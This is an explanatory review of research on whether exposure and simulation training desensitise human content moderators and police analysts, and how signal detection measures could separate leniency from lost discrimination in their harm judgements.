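# Does exposure or simulation training desensitise human evaluators to harmful content and change their judgements?

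## What is being claimed, and how a change in judgement is measured

Evaluators here are people who decide whether an item, such as a post or an image, is harmful, or how harmful it is. The best known are content moderators, who check what users put on online platforms against the platforms' rules. Police analysts do comparable work on seized phones and computers, data annotators label the examples that software learns from, and red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful output to find its faults. Some of the material they see is violent, abusive or dangerous. Some employers prepare staff for it with planned exposure to distressing material, simulated tasks or courses in coping with stress. This preparation might spare people distress, but it might also desensitise them, so that they let through material they should stop. Researchers have studied moderators and police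 far more than people who judge the outputs of AI models, so arguments about model outputs usually have to rely on evidence from another field.

A moderator typically works through a queue of items that users or software have flagged. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) puts each decision at roughly 10 to 30 seconds, with sometimes thousands in a shift. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) describes working days of nine or ten hours, with volume quotas and accuracy targets. Much of the queue is mundane. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one company. About a third had come across child sexual abuse material and three quarters had come across hate speech, but only 29% said they saw content they found distressing every day.

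A moderator has to decide whether an item breaks a rule, which is a different question from whether it is horrible. Police analysts make a similar decision under stricter criteria. Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023), in *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, explain that British analysts review by hand all material that is not already in a national database. They decide whether a child is present, and they establish whether the material is indecent by sorting it into three legal categories according to the sexual activity it shows. Steiger and colleagues also mention an annotation project in which intensive work on ordinary news articles gave some annotators nightmares.

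### Several ways of going numb

In everyday speech, "numb" covers several conditions with different causes. The narrowest is habituation, in which the response to a stimulus weakens with repetition. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) revised the standard description of habituation. Its definition, quoted in the review *Habituation to pain*, excludes cases where the senses or muscles are tired. The response can recover with time. A moderator who no longer flinches when she sees the same re-uploaded clip for the tenth time in a morning has habituated to that clip, but she may flinch again after a week's holiday.

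Desensitisation is wider and lasts longer than habituation. It is a weakening of the emotional response to a whole class of material, whether it arises by itself or through training. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* defines it more broadly, as the shrinking of any cognitive, emotional or physiological response with repeated exposure, which would include habituation. The paper adds that desensitisation can be useful because it lets people carry on in circumstances that might otherwise overwhelm them with fear. For *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 22 staff of an English police force, some of whom said that their distress had faded with repetition and that only novel content still provoked a strong reaction. An analyst who feels nothing over the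 usual images but is shaken by a new kind is desensitised to little beyond the material she knows.

Sensitisation is the opposite change, in which repeated exposure makes the response stronger. *Habituation and sensitization in primary headaches* summarises the dual-process theory that Groves and Thompson proposed in the 1970s, which holds that habituation and sensitisation compete. When sensitisation occurs, it dominates at first, so the response may rise before it falls. The theory concerns repeated stimuli in a single session, which is a much shorter exposure than a year of moderation. Strickland and colleagues report something like sensitisation in their interviews with seven analysts, who described being constantly alert in their private lives to any sign that someone might be abusing a child.

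Emotional detachment is something a person does to hold a feeling off, whereas a desensitised person feels less to begin with. One technician told Denk-Florea and colleagues that he or she could, to a degree, "detach myself emotionally" because the work had to get done. A detached analyst and a desensitised one would both look calm to a colleague, but detachment takes effort and can fail on a bad day.

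Burn-out, finally, is a reaction to the job more than to the images. *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (World Health Organization, 2019) defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed, with exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO does not class it as a medical condition. A moderator who no longer cares whether she handles beheadings or spam correctly is probably burnt out, but if she still gives spam her full attention, desensitisation is the better guess.

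### Four claims that do not entail one another

Someone who says that exposure training "desensitises" evaluators may mean any of four things:

- feelings about the material weaken;
- training brings this about without harming people;
- the effect transfers, that is, it carries over to new material and to the real task;
- evaluators' judgements of what is harmful change.

It is easy to slide down this list, and at every step the slide is a mistake.

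People's feelings can apparently weaken through exposure alone, without safe training. Denk-Florea and colleagues found the theme of desensitisation in 12 of their 22 interviews, although resilience training had formed no part of these people's preparation. Exposure had also done harm. The researchers found intrusive images or thoughts, meaning unwanted memories of the material, in 19 of the 22 interviews, so at least nine people must have described both desensitisation and intrusions, though most of the intrusions were short and sporadic. Different measures of a weakening response may also disagree. *Habituation to Pain in Patients with Chronic Pain* lists reflexes, ratings, skin conductance and brain recordings among the measures that researchers have used, and a person may report feeling calm while her skin conductance stays high.

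The effects of training might also fail to transfer. A course could safely reduce a trainee's distress at the images it uses and still leave her as vulnerable as before on her first day in the job. The police staff's reaction to novel content is one reason to take this possibility seriously. Animal research offers only an analogy. *Chronic Unpredictable Mild Stress Model of Depression* describes rats that had got used to prolonged cold stress but then showed an enhanced hormonal response to a new stressor, physical restraint.

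Even if training does transfer and reviewers are calmer at work, their labels may not change. Steiger and colleagues report an experiment by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan in which Google moderators viewed images in greyscale. The moderators' mood improved, and they could still pick out the most extreme and violent images. This shows only that mood can improve without reviewers losing the ability to identify such images. It is limited evidence about training, because greyscale changes the image rather than the reviewer. Reviewers are also unlikely to misjudge the most extreme images, and a shift in judgement would appear first in borderline cases.

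An evaluator's labels can also change while her feelings stay the same, for instance because she is tired or because harmful items have become rare in her queue.

### Separating caution from confusion

If an evaluator misses more harmful items than she did a year ago, the misses alone do not show that she has become desensitised. The standard tool for investigating further is signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and later applied to diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the following method, described here in terms of harmful content.

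Every item seems harmful to the evaluator to some degree. Truly harmful items seem worse on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. For example, a threat in coded slang may seem mild, and a news photograph from a war may seem dreadful. She therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every item that seems more harmful than that. The hit rate H is the share of harmful items she flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of harmless items she flags. Her miss rate is 1 − H. H and F both rise if she lowers the cut-off and fall if she raises it. She can raise H while lowering F only by getting better at telling the two groups apart.

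To pull these influences apart one converts each rate into a z score, the point on the standard normal curve that has that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 0.50 gives 0, a rate of 0.90 gives 1.28, and a rate of 0.10 gives −1.28. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination as the distance between the averages of the harmful and harmless groups, in standard deviations. It is zero for an evaluator who cannot tell the groups apart. The second, c, locates the criterion relative to the neutral point between the two groups. It is positive when she wants more evidence before calling something harmful and negative when she wants less. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its sign, so anyone comparing studies has to check which convention each one uses.

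In this invented example, an evaluator judges 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, then another 100 of each a year later. The table shows her initial results and two possible sets of later results.

| | Harmful items flagged (of 100) | Harmless items flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| A year later: leniency | 80 | 5 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| A year later: lost discrimination | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |

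At the start, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56, and c is 0 because the two z scores cancel out. Under leniency, the z scores become 0.84 and −1.64. The criterion rises by 0.40, while d′ falls by only 0.07, far less than the chance variation in samples of this size. She still tells harmful from harmless items about as well as before, but she needs more evidence of harm before she acts. Under lost discrimination, the z scores are 0.84 and −0.84, so c stays at 0 but d′ falls to 1.68, which means she has become worse at telling the two kinds of item apart.

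In both cases she misses 20 harmful items out of 100, twice as many as before. A miss rate therefore cannot identify desensitisation, or even distinguish leniency from lost discrimination. The number of items she flags is no better as a measure. It falls from 100 to 85 under leniency, but stays at 100 under lost discrimination even though her errors have doubled from 20 to 40.

The distinction matters because the two changes call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors who find fewer faulty goods as their shift goes on. Usually their criterion has moved, and that finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty goods from sound ones. It seems that an evaluator of harmful content who has become lenient would need a reminder of where the threshold is, while one who has become worse at telling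 harmful content from harmless would need rest, retraining or clearer examples.

*The Impact of Perceptual Adaptation and Real Exposure to Catastrophic Events*, an experiment on how people recognise emotion in faces, associates desensitisation with higher thresholds for detecting emotion and sensitisation with lower ones. It is a guess that the same pattern would hold in content review, but if it did, c would rise for desensitised evaluators and fall for sensitised ones. An evaluator who uses her own distress to judge how bad an item is might also discriminate less well once she loses that distress, which would lower d′. For an evaluator who works from the rulebook, neither c nor d′ need change.

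If every item feels somewhat milder to her and her cut-off stays the same, H and F change just as they would if her feelings had stayed the same and she had decided to flag less. The calculated c rises in both cases. "Leniency" therefore describes her labels, and finding out why they changed requires measuring her feelings separately.

The two formulas separate discrimination from criterion cleanly only if both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, and simple yes/no answers cannot test that assumption. Severity ratings can help, because a five-point scale contains four cut-offs, each with its own H and F, which can be used to check the widths of the curves. The ratings also show whether a falling average comes from a shift in all the cut-offs or from the ratings of bad and mild items moving closer together. Another limit is that a rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite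 z score. One common repair is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind, before calculating the rates.

### When a lower rating is the right one

These numbers can be calculated only after someone has established which items are harmful. Otherwise, we can tell that an evaluator's severity ratings have dropped, but not whether the drop is an error.

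In another invented case, a newcomer who is shocked by much of what she sees flags 95 of 100 harmful items and 30 of 100 harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.17 and a c of −0.56. Six months later she flags 90 and 10, the starting point of the evaluator in the table. She now misses twice as many harmful items, and she may well feel less, but her wrong labels have fallen from 35 to 20. Judged by the rules, she tells the items apart better and no longer leans towards "harmful". This is better calibration, meaning that her labels have moved towards the written standard, but an observer who knew only her misses or her average severity rating would have mistaken it for hardening.

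A criterion of zero is not necessarily correct, though. A platform that considers a missed threat worse than a wrongful removal has reason to want a negative c. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who deliberately combined two criteria, first reading all the images with a liberal one and then re-examining the positive ones with a conservative one.

The British legal categories grade an image by the kind of sexual activity it shows, not by how upsetting it is. The staff Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed found material more upsetting when the victim was crying, when a video had sound, or when a child resembled one they knew. If an analyst at first grades an image too high because the child is crying, and later grades it as the law requires, she has lowered her severity rating and corrected a mistake. Where a rulebook requires evaluators to rate how much suffering an item shows,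 the same emotional reaction might be useful evidence, and losing it might make their judgements worse.

A practical way to detect such shifts is to add anchor items to the queue, which are items with a known or earlier label that the evaluator sees again. If the label is only her own answer from last year, a different answer now shows that her judgement has changed but not whether it has improved, because last year's answer may have been wrong. If a panel labelled the item under the written rules, the comparison also shows whether she has moved towards the standard or away from it. Panel labels still need to be kept up to date, because a label that was right under last year's policy may be wrong under this year's. Steiger and colleagues note that moderation policies are complex, depend on local law and culture, and keep changing.

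The rules may also be poor, and an evaluator who follows a lax policy exactly would still score perfectly against it. Two of the police staff in the study by Denk-Florea and colleagues were uneasy about their dulled reactions because they feared for their sense of right and wrong. Scoring their decisions against a rulebook could not show whether that fear was justified.

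## Whether people who review distressing material for a living become numb to it

Many people who review distressing material for a living say they become numb to it, at least to the kinds they see most. An investigator told Denk-Florea and colleagues that the images at first caused nausea and light-headedness, but that each repetition felt a little easier and within a few weeks it was "almost nothing really". The investigator said they would now happily eat sandwiches while reviewing, but did not know how the work might be affecting them subconsciously.

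The 22 interviews took place at the participants' workplace in June 2019 and lasted 22 minutes on average. Participants had spent between one and 17 years in their current roles, so some were recalling a change that had happened years earlier. Some could still be distressed, and not only by novel content. A detective who was used to images on a screen had a nightmare after reading a description of a child's murder. One technician had grown more sensitive over the years and attributed this to having had children.

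Some of the calm may come from seeing and hearing less of the material, so a technician who is less upset than she used to be may not have become desensitised at all. Sixteen of the 22 described ways of limiting their exposure, such as keeping images at thumbnail size, turning off the sound or watching only snippets of a video.

Moderators describe something similar. For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, Spence and Bifulco (2023) interviewed 11 full-time moderators from eight countries, all of whom had handled child sexual abuse material. Their ability to detach from it seemed to develop over the first few months. One said that colleagues "transform into robots" and suppress their emotions, which sounds more like detachment than desensitisation. The researchers use "desensitisation" for the extreme end of this detachment. A couple of moderators wondered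 whether being able to do the work meant something was wrong with them, much as two of the police staff had feared for their sense of right and wrong. The effect was uneven here too, as one moderator who owned a dog never got used to bestiality.

*Content Moderator Startle Response* (Bharucha, Steiger and colleagues, 2022) studied 78 newcomers, none of whom had been in the job for more than six months. Thirty-eight worked for TaskUs in the Philippines and 40 for Sutherland Global Services in Estonia, both of which moderate content under contract for other companies. Despite its title, the study was a qualitative one of moderators' experiences, not a physiological one. It concluded that transparency, understanding and preparedness, from recruitment onwards, help moderators to habituate. That may be right, but themes from interviews cannot be used to estimate how many newcomers habituate or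 by how much. Both employers also have a commercial interest in the idea that good preparation works.

### More exposure, more distress

Two surveys found that the moderators who see the most distressing material are the most distressed, which is the opposite of what one might expect if repetition simply wore distress away.

Spence and colleagues recruited moderators online for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024). Of the 213 who started the survey, 167 finished it, and participants had been moderators for more than four years on average. The survey measured general psychological distress and secondary trauma, meaning symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder that come from contact with other people's suffering. Moderators who encountered distressing material every day scored higher on both than those who encountered it less than once a month,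 which the researchers call a dose-response effect. They found no such effect on wellbeing.

Anyone could take that survey, and traumatised moderators may have been more willing than others to answer. The replication by Spence and DeMarco largely avoids this problem because 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company took part. The table shows how much higher the daily group scored than the other groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

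| Daily exposure compared with | Psychological distress (scale 0 to 40) | Secondary trauma (scale 17 to 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly exposure | 4.5 points (0.6 to 8.4) | 8.7 points (2.5 to 14.9) |
| Less frequent exposure | 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) | 8.9 points (3.2 to 14.6) |

The gaps in the bottom row are substantial, at about 0.65 and 0.74 of a standard deviation, but the intervals are wide and the true effects could be much smaller. Moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored only about 0.2 points higher on either scale than those with less, so daily contact seems to be what matters. Perhaps it leaves no time to recover, or perhaps daily reviewers differ in other ways.

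A subtler problem is that the moderators reported their own exposure. A numb moderator who counts only what upsets her will report little exposure and little distress, while a colleague with the same queue who is still easily upset will report a lot of both. Numbness could then help create the correlation between exposure and distress that seems to be evidence against it. The wording of the 2024 survey guarded against this by referring to things "the average person might find upsetting". Spence and DeMarco describe their measure as exposure to content that moderators found distressing, which leaves more room for the error.

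### Whether the workplace matters more than the dose

In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and symptoms was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Spence and colleagues conclude that the work environment protects people. It may, but the same result would appear if the teams with the worst material also had the worst working conditions, or if exposure itself made people withdraw from colleagues. A more direct test would be whether distress rises less with exposure among supported moderators than among unsupported ones.

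Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing content. In the survey, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD and 48.5% scored above the cut-off for depression. The PTSD analysis covered the 90 moderators who reported the kind of trauma required for a diagnosis. Among them, each extra hour of exposure a day was associated with 0.64 more points on the symptom scale, but the confidence interval ran from −0.64 to 1.91, so the data are compatible with no effect.

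PTSD severity was much more strongly linked to avoidant coping (such as denial or drinking) and negative automatic thoughts (such as feeling that one is up against the world) than to hours. The standardised coefficients were 0.31 for avoidant coping, 0.67 for negative automatic thoughts and 0.09 for hours. A standardised coefficient is the difference in symptoms, in standard deviations, that goes with a difference of one standard deviation in the predictor. A better workplace culture was linked to somewhat less depression (−0.16) but had no detectable link with PTSD.

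Exposure may still matter despite this result. Moderators typically spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, possibly because employers limit it, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that such a narrow range makes an effect of dose hard to detect. The model also controlled for how many intrusions people had and how much the worst one distressed them. If long hours harm people by causing intrusions, this hides most of that harm. Intrusions are also a symptom of PTSD, so distress about them would be expected to predict PTSD severity.

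The same researchers compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see distressing content. Clinical interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms 1.5 standard deviations higher, but the moderators' average was only 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80, and just one of them met the criteria for a current diagnosis. Part of the gap also seems to come from the method, because interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which included all 19 moderators but only one of the 26 others. The figures for mood disorders are small but easier to interpret. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, and nobody in the comparison group did.

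### Numb at work, distressed outside it

The interviews and surveys are consistent, because the interviews describe how a person changes over time, whereas the surveys compare different people at one moment. Suppose the distress score of a moderator with daily exposure falls from 20 to 14 over a year, while that of a moderator with monthly exposure falls from 10 to 8. Both have become less distressed, but a survey at the end of the year would still show more distress in the moderator with more exposure.

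A person can also be numb and still have symptoms. A police manager told Denk-Florea and colleagues about a video of an abused child in a yellow dress. Long afterwards, seeing a girl with a yellow bag in a shop would start the video playing in the manager's head. A technician had a flashback while friends were changing their child's nappy, and felt unable to go near the child. Moderators told Spence and Bifulco that thoughts of abuse material intruded during sex with their partners, and a couple of them had tried to avoid children, especially ones who might become upset.

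All of this happened away from the material. These people had habituated to abusive images on a screen at work, but ordinary things outside work can still set off an intrusion. Gauthier and colleagues summarise a standard account of PTSD in which cues that accompanied a frightening event can later trigger memories, bodily arousal and avoidance. On that account, an analyst might get used to thousands of images and still react as strongly as before to a certain shade of yellow. Avoidance probably helps to preserve the reaction, since someone who stays away from children gives it fewer chances to fade. A single video can be enough to cause such a reaction, so it matters little that the response to the average image has weakened.

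Numbness may sometimes itself be a symptom. Clinicians count feeling detached from other people and being unable to feel positive emotions among the signs of PTSD. Research on crime scene examiners, who collect physical evidence at crime scenes, is consistent with this. *Crime scene examiners' mental health* (Ben Salah, Mickelsson Blomqvist and Ghazinour, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and lists numbness and emotional blunting as common complaints, alongside intrusive imagery and fatigue. It also reports that avoidance seems to lower distress in the short term but contribute to trouble with emotions later. In the small American sample of Gauthier and colleagues, which included the comparison workers, people who relied more on avoidant coping had more severe PTSD symptoms three months later (a standardised coefficient of 0.50). Avoidant coping covers much more than going numb, so this is only indirect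 evidence that numbness does harm.

The comparison with crime scenes is limited because examiners smell and touch what they work on, and may spend hours next to a body. The findings in the review also vary a good deal. A study of 2,028 British forensic investigators found high rates of PTSD, anxiety and burn-out, while a study of 76 examiners in Texas found little stress or anxiety. Nineteen Australian forensic staff showed no burn-out, but this is roughly what one would expect because their peers and supervisors had identified them as resilient.

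The police staff said that some of their symptoms tended to disappear as they gained experience. Denk-Florea and colleagues suggest that the people who were still badly affected may not yet have reached a useful level of desensitisation. They add that nobody has investigated whether desensitisation protects people from secondary trauma.

### Who is left to interview

All these studies recruited people who still did the work, or at least had not left the field. One moderator told Spence and Bifulco that turnover was higher in teams that handled child abuse or terrorism than in those that handled bullying or election misinformation. Other moderators said that staff often left when they had children or planned to. Spence and Bifulco suspect that people who could not switch off their emotions did not last long, and the 2024 survey's discussion raises the same possibility.

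A workforce can appear to become numb simply because its most distressed members leave. In a hypothetical group of 100 recruits, 50 react strongly to the material, with a distress score of 8, and 50 react mildly, with a score of 4, so the average is 6. If 40 of the strong reactors resign within a year and nobody's reactions change, the average among the remaining 60 is 4.7, a fall of more than a fifth.

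Other people's resignations cannot explain the change that the investigator with the sandwiches described, because it was a change in one person. But resignations can make such accounts seem more typical than they are, since colleagues who still felt sick after six weeks may have left before the researchers came.

Departures also affect the dose-response finding, probably by making exposure look less harmful than it is. If the people most hurt by daily exposure resign, a survey's daily-exposure group will over-represent those who can bear it. Transfers bias the finding in the same direction. One technician in the English force told managers that the images had become hard to cope with, and ended up in a unit with far fewer of them. In a survey, that person would count as a distressed employee with low exposure.

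The 2024 survey found no link between time in the job and either distress or secondary trauma. If moderators steadily became numb and numbness protected them, those who had served longest should have been better off, and should have looked better still once the worst affected had left. Accumulating harm may cancel out both effects. It is equally possible that most of the change happens in the first few months, as the interviews suggest. A sample with an average of four years' service would mostly miss that change.

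None of the moderator surveys measured people before they started the job, which would help to settle this. Eleven of the 19 American moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers. Moderation might have caused this difference, or people with a history of depression might be more likely to take or keep such jobs. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out pre-existing differences, and call for studies that follow workers from their first days until they leave. Their data come from June 2021 to August 2024, so the pandemic may have raised some of the scores.

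People's own reports can understate or overstate how the work affects them. Some of the moderators in Spence and Bifulco's study insisted that the job had not affected them, but when questioned further they always described some past or present difficulty. One of the police staff was absorbed in the work and noticed its effects only when the exposure stopped. Someone may therefore be right that she feels numb to the images without recognising how the work has affected her. Questionnaires, on the other hand, can exaggerate illness. Five of the 19 American moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed only one moderator with the disorder.

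### What happens to their decisions

None of this evidence shows whether numb reviewers judge material differently. In their surveys, Spence and her colleagues measured symptoms, coping and working conditions, as did Gauthier and colleagues. The interviews with police and moderators covered participants' feelings and how those feelings affected their lives. None of the studies tested how accurately participants classified material or how severe they thought it was. The closest evidence in the police interviews is a joke by a technician who had been looking at software that categorised images with 92% accuracy, and who said this was better than the staff managed.

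Ben Salah and colleagues link crime scene examiners' stress, which is different from numbness, to poorer judgement. One of their main sources is a study of 41 forensic examiners' own views on stress and support at work. Examiners who say that stress can affect their decisions may well be right, but self-reports don't measure errors.

The review gives more weight to an experiment on generalisation learning, the ability to apply something learned in one situation correctly to another, but the experiment gives little support to either of the review's claims about it. Ben Salah and colleagues present it as a sign that trauma affects thinking "even among trained professionals", and credit training with reducing the damage. *A chink in the armor* (Haim-Nachum and Levy-Gigi, 2019) tested 82 healthy volunteers. Some saw traumatic images and others neutral ones, and the "training" was an instruction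 to attend either to the general setting or to particular objects. Both groups were equally good at learning and remembering which stimuli led to good or bad outcomes, but those who had seen traumatic images were worse at generalising about bad outcomes. Among them, those who had attended to objects carried bad expectations over too readily from one object to another, and those who had attended to settings did the same with settings, so the impairment appeared in whichever skill they had practised.

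Earlier research found a similar difference between real occupations. Crime scene police had trouble with negative objects and firefighters with negative settings. In *The hidden price of repeated traumatic exposure*, Levy-Gigi, Richter-Levin and Kéri (2014) argue that repeated exposure may cause harm that standard PTSD measures miss, since first responders tend to report few symptoms. Exposure might therefore have changed how a reviewer learns from bad experiences, even if she is calm and has a low symptom score.

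Moderating content is very different from doing a learning task, so the effect may not carry over. If it did, it might make reviewers stricter rather than more lenient. A moderator who had come to expect harmful content whenever she saw a certain object or setting could start flagging harmless items that contain it, even as she became less distressed.

Employers may already have much of the evidence needed to settle this. Spence and Bifulco cite press reports that companies regularly audited moderators' decisions and expected them to be more than 95% accurate by the company's own standards. A company that had kept audit results from each moderator's first weeks onward could check whether misses or false alarms changed as the initial shock wore off, and whether moderators who left had made different decisions from those who stayed. Spence and DeMarco note that much of the research in this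 field stays inside private companies, which have reason to fear that publishing it would help competitors, attract bad publicity or lead to lawsuits.

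## What simulated moderation experiments show

The studies of moderators and police staff measured how people felt but did not test their decisions. Researchers running a mock moderation job can measure both, because they choose the images and decide in advance which ones break the rules. They can also assign people to conditions at random, so a difference in distress between two groups is unlikely to come from prior differences between the people in them.

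A group at Flinders University in Australia built a simulated moderation task and published several experiments with it in 2026. The group studies what makes moderation more or less harmful, and uses the task mainly to test ways of protecting moderators. It did not design the task as training. Each volunteer does the task once, for about 35 minutes, so the results cannot show whether people get used to the work.

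### One session, step by step

Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, recruited volunteers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. A session goes as follows:

1. The volunteer reads about moderators' work and studies a set of rules based on Facebook's community standards.
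2. She answers six practice questions about the rules, and cannot continue if she gets more than two wrong.
3. She fills in questionnaires about her current anxiety and mood.
4. She judges 32 images, one at a time. For each she says whether it breaks the rules and, if so, which one, such as the rule on violent death, self-injury or harm to animals.
5. She fills in the same questionnaires again.
6. She reads unrelated science articles for five minutes and presses a key whenever one of the images comes back to her unbidden. Afterwards she rates how vivid, distressing and unwanted these intrusions were.

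Of the 32 images, 14 clearly broke the rules, and over 93% of the people in pilot tests had said so. Another ten, including one of a knife at someone's neck with no visible wound, were unpleasant but debatable, and agreement on these ranged from about 35% to 89%. Five, including one of a soldier on a stretcher without visible injuries, looked ominous but broke no rule. The other three were neutral scenes, such as a park.

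Fourteen working moderators reviewed the simulation and said it accurately reflected their role. In a separate survey, moderators from various platforms tended to agree that the decision procedure matched their own. These moderators were confirming that the kind of decision was realistic, but a real shift differs in other ways. Lewitzka and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers had no time limit or accuracy target, saw no video or child abuse material, and worked without colleagues.

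The session still upsets people. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) put 202 people through a version with a slightly different mix of images. Average anxiety rose from 9.28 to 14.25 on a scale from 6 to 24, and negative mood from 12.35 to 17.57 on a scale from 10 to 50. People reported almost ten intrusions on average in the five minutes of reading, but the number varied widely, and one person reported 135.

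### Imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists who handle traumatic images advise them to picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough and colleagues found no tests of this advice, so they asked 100 of their volunteers, chosen at random, to try it. These volunteers had to correctly answer a question about the instruction and describe what the glass would look like at their own desk. They also received three reminders during the task.

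The glass group had 9.4 intrusions on average and the control group 9.9. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.31). The Bayes factor was 6.38 in favour of no effect, which means the results were about six times as likely if the glass did nothing as if it did something. That ratio depends on how large an effect the researchers assumed was plausible beforehand, and they used a default assumption. Anxiety and mood changed by about the same amount in both groups.

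The paper's title is a little too strong, though. Among the 148 people who rated their intrusions, the glass group found them less vivid (4.80 against 5.60 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive. Their distress ratings were also half a point lower, but this could easily be chance. McDonough and colleagues call the evidence on the quality of intrusions mixed and advise against recommending the technique. The glass makes the images come back a bit fainter but just as often, which seems only a small benefit to a moderator.

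The result is also weak evidence about psychological distance in general, because people who imagined the glass felt no further from the images than the others did. Perhaps sitting behind a computer screen already provides most of the distance possible. A meta-analysis that McDonough and colleagues cite found that distancing techniques had a medium-sized effect on emotions.

Anxiety rose by 6.2 points among the 40 people who thought the glass had helped, compared with 3.7 points among the 60 who thought it had not. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suspect that the people most upset by the images were also the most eager to believe in a remedy. If so, techniques that do nothing could score well in surveys that ask moderators whether a wellness technique "works for them".

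### Blurred and colourless images

Meta lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. In their first study, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to see images blurred, in greyscale or unmodified. Anxiety rose and mood worsened in all three groups, by about the same amount in each group. The anxiety and mood data were 17 to 25 times as likely if modifying the images had no effect as if it had some effect.

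The intrusion counts were less conclusive. The blur group reported 42% more intrusions than the control group, but the confidence interval ran from 6% fewer to more than twice as many. Participants in the blur group said they had tried hard to imagine the hidden details, and the researchers suggest that they may have mentally filled in what the blur hid. That would explain why blurring did not help, but the study was not designed to test it.

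In the second study, 365 people chose their own format. Seventy per cent chose the unmodified images, and about half of these said they wanted their decisions to be accurate. The 110 who chose blur or greyscale did not do measurably better on anxiety or mood, and had about as many intrusions (8.8 against 9.2). They found their intrusions more distressing (d = 0.31), probably because squeamish people were more likely to choose a softer format. This study is more compatible with a small benefit than the first, because negative mood rose by 0.18 standard deviations less in the group with modified images (interval from 0.40 less to 0.04 more).

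Again, people thought greyscale had protected them more than the scores suggest. About two thirds of those who chose it said it had made the images less impactful.

### Whether judging the images makes them worse

*The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* (2026) tested in three experiments whether thinking about what an image means, as moderators must, fixes it in memory. It first compared people who made decisions about what the images showed with people who made decisions about their composition (N = 222). Those who judged the content had fewer intrusions, and rated them as less unwanted and less intense. When the comparison was repeated with 225 new participants, the two groups did not differ.

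The third experiment (N = 221) replaced the composition task with no task. This time the only difference was in mood, which worsened more among people who only looked at the images. Together, the experiments give no sign that judging the images makes exposure more harmful. If the mood result holds up, showing recruits disturbing images without a task could be a slightly worse introduction to the job than letting them judge the images, but the result comes from a single experiment.

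### Baby animals in the breaks

Measures meant to protect moderators can also increase their distress. In 2022, Cook, Cai and Wohn gave experienced moderators a simulated task and showed them pleasant pictures, such as baby animals, during breaks. McDonough and colleagues report that the moderators' stress and emotional distress rose. Cook and her colleagues thought the pictures might have triggered compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from taking on other people's suffering.

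Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, a study of softened hate speech, add that Cook's moderators were reading sexist, racist and threatening text. They also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions in people annotating footage of car accidents. The two experiments used different material, participants and pictures, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. It seems unsafe to assume that cheerful material is harmless, at least for experienced moderators.

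### Softer material as an indirect test of judgement

None of this yet shows whether people who feel less judge differently. One possible test is to soften the material so that reviewers feel less, then check whether their labels change. This works only if the softening weakens their feelings without removing anything they need for the decision. If it does remove something they need, a change in labels might only mean that they could not see the material properly.

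In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had Mechanical Turk workers sort nine images each into categories such as "sex and nudity", "graphic content" and "safe". One group saw the images unblurred, another saw them under a fixed medium blur, and a third saw them under a fixed strong blur. The other three groups started with the strong blur but could reduce it, one with a slider, one by clicking on a small region and one by hovering the mouse over a small region.

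Fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it was medium and 27 points when it was strong, compared with unblurred images. The three groups who could remove the blur were about as accurate and as fast as those who saw the original images. Missing detail therefore appears to have caused most of the errors.

The effects on mood were less consistent. Workers with the slider reported more positive mood than the unblurred group, and those with the hover tool reported less emotional exhaustion. For example, 18% of the hover group agreed that they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40% of the unblurred group. None of the three adjustable designs changed negative mood. To answer the exhaustion questions, workers had to imagine a whole job based on nine images, and Das and colleagues ran enough comparisons that one or two positive results could be due to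 chance.

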